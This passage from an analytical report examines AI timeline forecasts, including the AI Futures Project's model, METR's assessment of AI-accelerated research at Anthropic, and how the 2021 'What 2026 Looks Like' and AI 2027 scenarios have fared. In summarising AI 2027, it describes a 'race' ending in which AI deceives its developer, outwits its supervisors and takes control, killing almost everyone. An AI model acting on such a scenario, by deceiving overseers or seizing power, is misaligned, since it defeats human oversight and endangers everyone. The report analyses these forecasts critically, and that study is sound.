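Next, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute would produce an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally chose the task horizon that such a system would need and worked out the effective compute from that. The choice is hard to justify. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as he and his colleagues reported. If the task horizon doubles every four months, that change alone would bring the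 date forward by six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite task horizon would be enough.

They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the time left until an automated coder is

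$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Here $u_0$ is the present uplift, $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and $d$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were 2 for $u_0$, 20 for $u_{\text{AC}}$ and five months for $d$. With these values, uplift needs $\log_2 19$, or 4.25, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

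The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs 32× uplift, not 20× | September 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4×, not 2× | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04×, not 2× | Spring 2030 |

The most awkward uncertainty is how much AI already helps engineers. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4× on average in an April survey. A METR study found between 1.04× and 1.2×, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The same formula gives dates more than two and a half years apart, depending on whether one uses the low or high end of this evidence.

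The model's last step is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI that writes code lets researchers run more experiments. As effective compute grows, AI also gains "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute further. The speed-up has limits, because experiments use computing power and good ideas become harder to find. A revision in August also accounted for the training that a company needs before a software improvement shows up in a finished AI system, which made the very fastest accelerations less likely.

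Users of the model still disagree. For the automated coder, Kokotajlo's 10–90% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. These ranges combine the model's output with each author's own judgment, which seems to influence them heavily.

Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods, based on task horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates under Kokotajlo's estimates. But the methods differ only in how they set the requirement for an automated coder. They share the rest of the model, so they could easily all be wrong together.

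### How the medians moved

The authors forecast several milestones, which the table separates because a forecast for a different milestone is easy to mistake for a revised forecast. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what the authors mean by AGI. The forecasts from 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

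| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| AGI, or top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | Early 2030s |
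| | November 2025 | About 2030 | Mid-2030s |
| | November 2026 | Late 2020s | Late 2020s |

The last row is approximate because in November 2026 the authors' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In April, their medians for it had already moved earlier by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo forecast 2027 in both August and November, but for different milestones. The August forecast was for an automated coder, and the November forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher, which is much harder to build.

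### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), not everyone on the team agreed.

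The public evidence is mostly a trend in model scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

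METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. AI was mainly helping human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but METR itself says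 that outsiders have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best objection to the public part of the evidence. According to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR thought that newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part of its case that Anthropic had left in. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot test the rest of METR's case.

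Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She lowers this to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas are running out sooner.

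Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which fits her figure. METR considered those polls very loose evidence, and the calculation depends on a simple formula for how labor and computing power combine.

### From 4% to "likely"

The AI Futures authors responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as an AI R&D acceleration of about 1.7, meaning that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI systems' help with the research. They added roughly 80% of the 0.9 increase on the chart to a baseline of 1 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had judged that events overall were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

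Their model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November below 4%. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development.

The new forecast draws on several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the old model. The model runs many times with different settings, and the filter keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring the acceleration to have been 1.2 in May moved the date later. Extrapolating research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff's own reports of their uplift gave mid-2028.

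The February date depends heavily on METR's estimate. On Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs would pass the filter, and in those runs AI was already speeding up research unusually fast. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter keeps the wrong runs. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, with 80% of the increase still due to AI, the acceleration would be 1.24, and with Ord's 1.4 it would be 1.32. Either would have been much closer to what the August model predicted. METR's evidence also concerns tasks that a machine or a person can grade clearly, and Naam doubts that gains on such tasks carry over to ordinary research.

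Some people accept the evidence but give lower odds. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that timelines should be shorter, but thinks some people are treating a realistic possibility as the default. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. This doesn't necessarily make him more cautious than the AI Futures forecasters, because his figure is close to the lower end of what they give for top-expert-dominating AI, and superintelligence is a harder milestone.

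### Do large revisions discredit a forecaster?

A forecaster who never revised anything would be easy to distrust, but some kinds of revision are also a bad sign. One kind, according to probability theory, is a change the forecaster already expected. If someone gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 50% next month, they should say 50% now. They may expect to change their mind, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, should cancel out. For example, they could have a one-in-four chance of moving to 60% and a three-in-four chance of moving to 20%, which averages 30%.

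This rule applies to probabilities, but a median can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The invented spread of dates at the start of the report had a median of 2032. If 2030 begins and the event still hasn't happened, the 29% of probability before then is ruled out, and the median of what is left is about 2035. This effect could explain some of the later dates that the AI Futures authors gave in 2025, though a few months of waiting can't explain a shift of three or four years.

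The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes:

$$\text{Movement} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2 \qquad \text{Reduction} = p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability given to one fixed event at time $t$. The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates rationally, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. More movement than that suggests overreacting to noise, and less suggests reacting too slowly.

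Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities, once a quarter, that an automated coder will arrive by the end of 2030.

| Forecaster | Five successive forecasts | Movement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 40%, 20%, 50%, 30%, 60% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Climber | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The first forecaster's movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.26. But a forecast of 60% is as uncertain as one of 40%, so the revisions have removed no uncertainty. The climber looks more sensible but has moved only half as much as the reduction in uncertainty calls for, and by the fourth forecast anyone could have guessed the direction of the fifth. The equality holds only on average, so one short series can't show that either forecaster is revising badly. If the event doesn't happen, the climber has to fall from 80% to zero, which raises the total movement to 0.68, against a reduction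 in uncertainty of 0.24.

The AI Futures authors' medians are not enough to run the test, which requires repeated probabilities for the same event. The direction of their revisions is only weak evidence. The medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

A more specific complaint is that evidence of the speed-up was already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report. Anyone who took that estimate seriously could have predicted which way an independent report would move the forecasts, so part of the November revision was late. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it was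 reasonable to revise further once METR had looked at the data.

The size of the revision is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the authors. If METR is right, leaving the forecast unchanged would have been worse. The August forecast is more of a problem, because it gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome only three months away, on a quantity central to the model. Outcomes with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate may yet prove too high, but the simplest explanation is that the model's range was too narrow. The causal model helped the authors work out what the surprise implied for later milestones, but its dates have not been shown to be reliable further ahead than those from a trend line.

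The November forecast also implies that they should expect another large revision. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 will move to about 0% or 100% soon after that date. Their expected movement over the next year is therefore 0.24, nearly as large as the zigzag forecaster's.

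## Single detailed scenarios of AI and how they have fared

A timelines model gives dates for milestones. People who write a single-path scenario must also decide which company reaches those milestones first, what governments do and how the public reacts, and fit it all into one dated story. Few people have tried this for AI, and only two such scenarios have much of a record of graded predictions, *What 2026 looks like* from 2021 and *AI 2027* from 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first and led the team that wrote the second.

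### Ten steps at 80%

If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. An eleventh step at 80% would lower it to about 9%. Adding a detail can never make the whole story more likely, because of the conjunction rule, which says that a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them.

The steps in an AI story usually aren't independent, because fast progress makes most of them likelier at once. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance of fast progress, which gives each step a 95% chance, and a one-in-three chance of slow progress, which gives each step a 50% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to

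$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.95)^{10} + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The table compares these two cases with an extreme one, in which a single cause decides everything.

| How the ten steps are related | All ten happen | At least seven happen | Five or fewer happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 88% | 3% |
| Fast or slow progress affects them all | 40% | 72% | 21% |
| They all happen or all fail | 80% | 80% | 20% |

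Positive correlation between steps makes a scenario more likely to be entirely right, but also more likely to be badly wrong. One step can also make another less likely. In some scenarios, companies race ahead despite an alarming AI accident, although the accident makes the race less likely. If two such steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance of both could be as low as 60%, compared with 64% if they were independent.

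If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 11%, however closely the steps are related. Kokotajlo writes his scenarios in this conditional way, assuming that one year has happened before he writes the next. Exact dates lower the odds much further. If each step has only a 25% chance of happening in the half-year that the story gives it, the chance that all ten do so is about one in a million. A dated story is therefore very unlikely to come true in full, and Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his scenario.

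### Why the longer story can seem likelier

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often break the conjunction rule, under which two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described a woman called Linda as 31, outspoken, and deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. About 85% of the students they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

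In another of their experiments, at a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which probably made the suspension easier to imagine.

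Critics have objected that some people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error was much rarer when people estimated how many out of 100 would fit each description. But misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers, since each group saw only one version. The first group may have given too low a figure because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the extra detail corrected an oversight. A vivid AI scenario could do the same for a reader who had never considered, say, a foreign government stealing an AI model. The reader would be right to raise their estimate of a theft, but the full story would still be less likely than the theft alone.

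### The case for writing one anyway

Kokotajlo's first argument for detail is that writers learn from it. He wrote in 2021 that most serious discussion of AI's future was abstract, and that trying to write a concrete example can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Someone might believe both that AI will do most research by 2028 and that a chip shortage will hold it back for years. Writing a story with dates forces them to reconcile the two. He also complained that most writers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't happen in order to prove a point.

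This is a persuasive account of what the writer gains from the exercise. Kokotajlo found that the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". But a consistent story can easily be false, and he admitted to leaving in things that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces a story with fewer surprises than a typical future. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, on average two of them won't happen.

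The second argument is that concrete claims let people check later who was right. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this argument for *AI 2027*, and the gradings below would have been impossible if the story had been vague. Most of the stories don't give probabilities, however, so Brier scores can't be calculated for them. A forecaster can give probabilities without writing a story. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five kinds of task, and for each it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing a specific easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

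Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held the errors in his 2021 story against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two forecasters, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to rely on a scenario, because the best of several stories may still be a poor guide.

The third argument is that a story can be wrong in its details and right in outline. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped theirs would "rhyme with reality". The table above partly supports this, because a story with an 11% chance of coming true in full has an 88% chance of getting at least seven steps right. But it is hard to decide which steps belong to the outline. If step three is that AI takes over AI research, and most later steps depend on it, then getting only steps one and two right is worth very little. Unless the writers name the essential steps beforehand,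 they or their supporters can choose them afterwards from whatever came true.

### "What 2026 Looks Like", year by year

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story for a workshop, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. A blogger extracted 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 from it and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
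|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** | **54%** |

Kokotajlo expected that in 2022 the big AI companies would turn their models into chatbots that were fun, erratic and popular enough for people to pay for them, though intellectuals would consider them shallow. He was right, as OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. He has said he expected the models of that December to be somewhat better than those available to the public.

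Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted that 2023 would bring "insane" hype, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue to recoup them within about a year. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* notes that training did cost more than \$100 million and that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about \$2 billion by the end of 2023. This may be the most impressive part of the scenario, since few people in 2021 expected such high training costs or revenue.

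Kokotajlo did worse on 2024. He expected the hype to fade and the chip shortage to ease as new factories opened. The grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also placed a US–China battle over chips, with export controls, in 2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted exports in late 2022. It adds that the wave of AI propaganda in the story never came. The story also mentions "Harris' election". Kamala Harris did run for president that year, but she lost.

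One of Kokotajlo's better predictions for 2024 shows how much a grade can depend on which model the grader uses for comparison. He wrote that the largest training run would still use only about $5\times10^{25}$ operations. The grader first compared this with a model trained with $3.5\times10^{24}$ operations, about 14 times less. A reader then suggested xAI's Grok-2, which used $3\times10^{25}$, and against that model the prediction looked very good.

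Nobody has graded 2025 and 2026 as systematically. In the story, AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which had already happened in 2022. More importantly, researchers lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer before answering, which fairly describes the "reasoning" models that AI companies began to release in late 2024. In the story's 2026, AI assistants finally do valuable work and stock investors are wildly enthusiastic about them, but world economic growth has not sped up. This broad picture of useful assistants without an economic boom has held up well.

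Kokotajlo was wrong about how AI would get there. He expected assistants to grow out of training on Diplomacy and video games, and when a reader later asked what he would change, he said he would put less emphasis on games. His political predictions were also wrong. In the story, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and Mormons have built a separate Christian email service, social network and payment processor. Kokotajlo concedes that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen". The grader thought the predictions about technology were generally better than those about society, as Wise had found for much older forecasts. The grader also thought the story was too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

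### How much of it was already expected?

The grader also scored each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A claim scored 1 if in 2021 it was already generally known, 2 if it was the expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on. Correctness, scored from 0 to 2, averaged 1.43, and correctness multiplied by difficulty averaged 3.37. Dividing the second average by the first gives 2.4, the average difficulty weighted by correctness, so the typical success was between the expert consensus and an extension of a trend. Every prediction that was plainly wrong scored at least 3 for difficulty.

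Some of the story had already happened when Kokotajlo posted it. The next day, he learned that chatbots in China had about 10 million active users and brought in \$420 million a year. He took his figures for the falling cost of computing mostly from Cotra's biological anchors report, with some adjustments. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the story seemed about right.

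This makes the achievement smaller, but not trivial. In 2021 hardly anyone outside the field had the same picture, and picking the right experts and trends is a large part of forecasting. But measuring his skill would require comparing his story with one written the same year by an equally informed colleague, and that comparison is missing. The grader instead compared him with Isaac Asimov, who averaged only 0.82 for correctness, and called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead.

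These grades are also rough. The grader assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague on the next scenario. The 35 predictions aren't independent, because many depend on the single judgement that companies would make money by training language models on more data with more computing power.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

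For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which, given the conjunction experiments, may also have made the scenario seem more likely to readers.

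The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the field. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes human ability in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government gives the AI companies a role similar to that of defense contractors. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race.

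AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses, switches to AI systems that people can monitor more easily, and keeps control, though a very small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the race ending first and say they were not trying to reach any particular result. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The second ending is therefore closer to working backwards from a chosen outcome, a method Kokotajlo had criticized in 2021.

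It isn't clear how fast the authors expected events to move. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, but Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, this means they saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower, so they should have expected a result somewhat behind the story.

### What the authors found when they graded it

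In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario by its pace instead of marking each claim right or wrong. They compared how fast each measurable quantity was moving with its pace in the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They chose 65% as their overall figure from several that were available.

| What they measured | Pace relative to *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
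| Average over categories, February 2026 | 58–66% |
| Average over individual predictions, mean | 75% |
| Average over individual predictions, median | 84% |
| Task horizon, against the curve on their published graph | 66% |
| Task horizon, against a central run of their April 2025 model | 104% |
| Regrading, August 2026 | 70–90% |

The individual predictions give a higher result partly because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which made their scenario look worse. They did so because they were less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what it would achieve, which is a sensible reason.

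The task horizon has two figures because the graph that the authors shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph predicted, which is the fairer test of what the authors told their readers. The fairer test of their model is the 104%, which compares progress with a typical run that reached the scenario's coding milestone on time.

AI 2027's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the predicted \$18 billion. Its valuation reached \$500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

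The scenario's worst category was how much AI speeds up software research, where progress ran at about 17% of the predicted pace. When the critical blog Second Thoughts discussed this figure, a co-author replied that it was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. In a reply on its own blog, the AI Futures Project explained that the speed-up by late 2025 was about what the team had thought it was in early 2025. AI had become more helpful over the year, but only enough to reach the level at which the scenario began. The prediction was wrong about the level but much less wrong about the direction and speed of change, a difference that can't be seen from the pace figure alone.

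The authors then used the overall pace to adjust their dates. In the story, the takeoff lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they put the takeoff slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that the story is right about the order of events and wrong only about their speed, so later dates won't correct the forecast if an essential step can't happen as described.

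By August, Kokotajlo was using a figure of about 75%. Part of the change came from Lifland and colleagues dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when measuring the current pace, but it makes the two gradings hard to compare.

The August review listed several misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's leading company also has security good enough to resist professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI did. Their largest error was on how much the public cared about AI, which had not changed in the survey measuring it. They came closer on China's best model, which they had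 put about six months behind America's, while one estimate made the gap four months. In February they had already noted that the leading US companies were within about two months of each other, not the scenario's three to nine.

### The figures for the end of 2026

*AI 2027* includes several numerical forecasts for the end of 2026, which are a better test than its forecasts for earlier dates because they were made 20 months ahead.

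| Quantity | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | \$55 billion | Above \$65 billion, July 2026 |
| Leading company's valuation | \$2.5 trillion | About \$1.4 trillion, September 2026 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9× | Roughly 2–2.4×, or 1.4–1.5× on METR's low estimate |
| 80% task horizon, central run of the 2025 model | About three working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes, May 2026 |

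Revenue passed the scenario's prediction early. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had topped \$65 billion by the end of July. Valuation was behind the scenario. OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about \$1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried in September. If the scenario's valuation grew at a steady rate from \$500 billion in June 2025 to \$2.5 trillion in December 2026, it would have reached \$1.4 trillion by about June. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and investors had not yet paid the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

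The scenario's research figure, 1.9, is harder to check because it covers only how much AI speeds up software progress. Based on METR's November report, AI Futures estimated that AI was making overall progress, which also includes growth in training compute, 1.7 times as fast. Cotra reasons that software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. By that reasoning, an overall speedup of 1.7 implies a software speedup of about 2 to 2.4, and the scenario would have been too slow. METR's low estimate implies a software speedup of 1.4 to 1.5, and the scenario would still be ahead of actual progress. Outsiders can't settle which is right without the evidence that Anthropic removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

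The scenario's task-horizon forecast looks worst. METR's May figure for an early version of Claude Mythos would have to double more than five times to reach three working weeks, which would take until early 2028 at four months per doubling. Newer models can presumably do better, but their horizon would have to be almost 40 times as long. The target is also uncertain because it depends on which of the forecasters' models is used. One gives three weeks, while a path through a newer one that matches the scenario's pace reaches about a year by the end of 2026.

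### Outside graders and rival predictions

Few outsiders have graded *AI 2027* properly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) judged that its predictions about agents had held up well, since agents had made great progress in coding and research but struggled with ordinary consumers. For instance, OpenAI's attempt to let people shop at Walmart through ChatGPT had produced poor results. But Observer relied on the *AI 2027* authors' own figure for the overall pace. In March 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog used GPT-5.4 Pro to estimate the pace and got 70%, which hardly counts as independent if the authors' grades were among the model's sources.

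Naam is the harshest outside critic. He argues that the scenario's task-horizon projection vastly overstates what AI can do in real research. He also calls forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate" in many cases. Both judgements can be right, because his complaint is about what benchmark scores mean in practice.

Other people have made dated predictions about AI without presenting them as a single scenario. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. A scorecard posted two years later found three of his claims on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to judge. That is a respectable start, but too few claims have been settled to show whether his forecasts are better or worse than his rivals'.

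The longest series of predictions has shorter lead times, of about a year. It comes from an industry review that has published predictions every year since 2018. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were hits. The publisher graded its own predictions, and they are bolder than most steps in a scenario, so the hit rate of 48% isn't directly comparable with the 54% for Kokotajlo's 2021 story. It does show that informed people are often wrong when they make specific claims only one year ahead.

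### A record with one main author

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is well known partly because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about scenarios in general. Suppose that 20 people had written such stories in 2021 and that each had a 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and people would still be talking about that one. Nobody knows how many other stories were written and forgotten. *AI 2027* is less affected by this selection because it became famous before most of its claims could be checked, but its authors chose the measures and did most of the grading themselves.

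The record is also weak evidence about the boldest part of the story. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends trends in spending, computing power and coding, as the 2021 story did. From 2027 it is about AI systems that do most of the research, outwit the people supervising them and change the balance of power between countries, and no one has a record of forecasting such things. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his earlier story for this reason. The two endings share every prediction that has come due so far, so even if all of those predictions were right, they would give no reason to prefer one ending to the other.

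The first serious tests come in 2027. Anthropic has made a similar prediction, of extremely capable AI by early that year. Redwood Research has proposed counting that prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously incapable of any of several feats, including automating most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to say very confidently whether the takeoff in their scenario would begin the following year.

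## Sets of scenarios for when no trend can be relied on

By late 2026 nobody could say with confidence whether the takeoff in *AI 2027* was one year away or ten. Scenario planners write a set of possible futures, usually three to five, instead of picking one, and look for decisions that would turn out acceptably in all of them. They don't claim that any particular future will happen, so we can't give the set a Brier score and have to judge the method in other ways.

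### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s, when he was a physicist at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had data on nuclear wars between superpowers, so there was no trend to extend. Kahn instead wrote step-by-step accounts of how such a war might start, spread or stop, and borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making. He wanted officials to notice the moments when someone could still choose differently. He later applied scenarios to the whole world in *The Year 2000*, whose list of a hundred inventions had a mixed record. The book starts from a "surprise-free" projection and then adds variations on it.

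Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, came to think that variations on an expected future were not enough. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalled that his team's first scenarios merely combined the obvious uncertainties about the oil market, and that managers could not use them. The team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack gave the example of the Ganges. Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper part of the river basin can predict that a flood will reach the foothills within about two days and the cities downstream a few days later.

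Demand for oil had grown steadily for decades, and most of Shell expected it to keep growing. Wack's team asked whether the exporting countries would want to meet it. Some, such as Saudi Arabia, were starting to earn more than they could usefully spend, so they might do better by leaving oil in the ground. In 1972 the team showed managers scenarios in which exporters held back supply and the price jumped. It also showed them that supply would keep up with demand only if there were what the planners called three miracles: enormous new discoveries, exporters willing to deplete their fields to meet their customers' needs, and no war or accident that interrupted supply.

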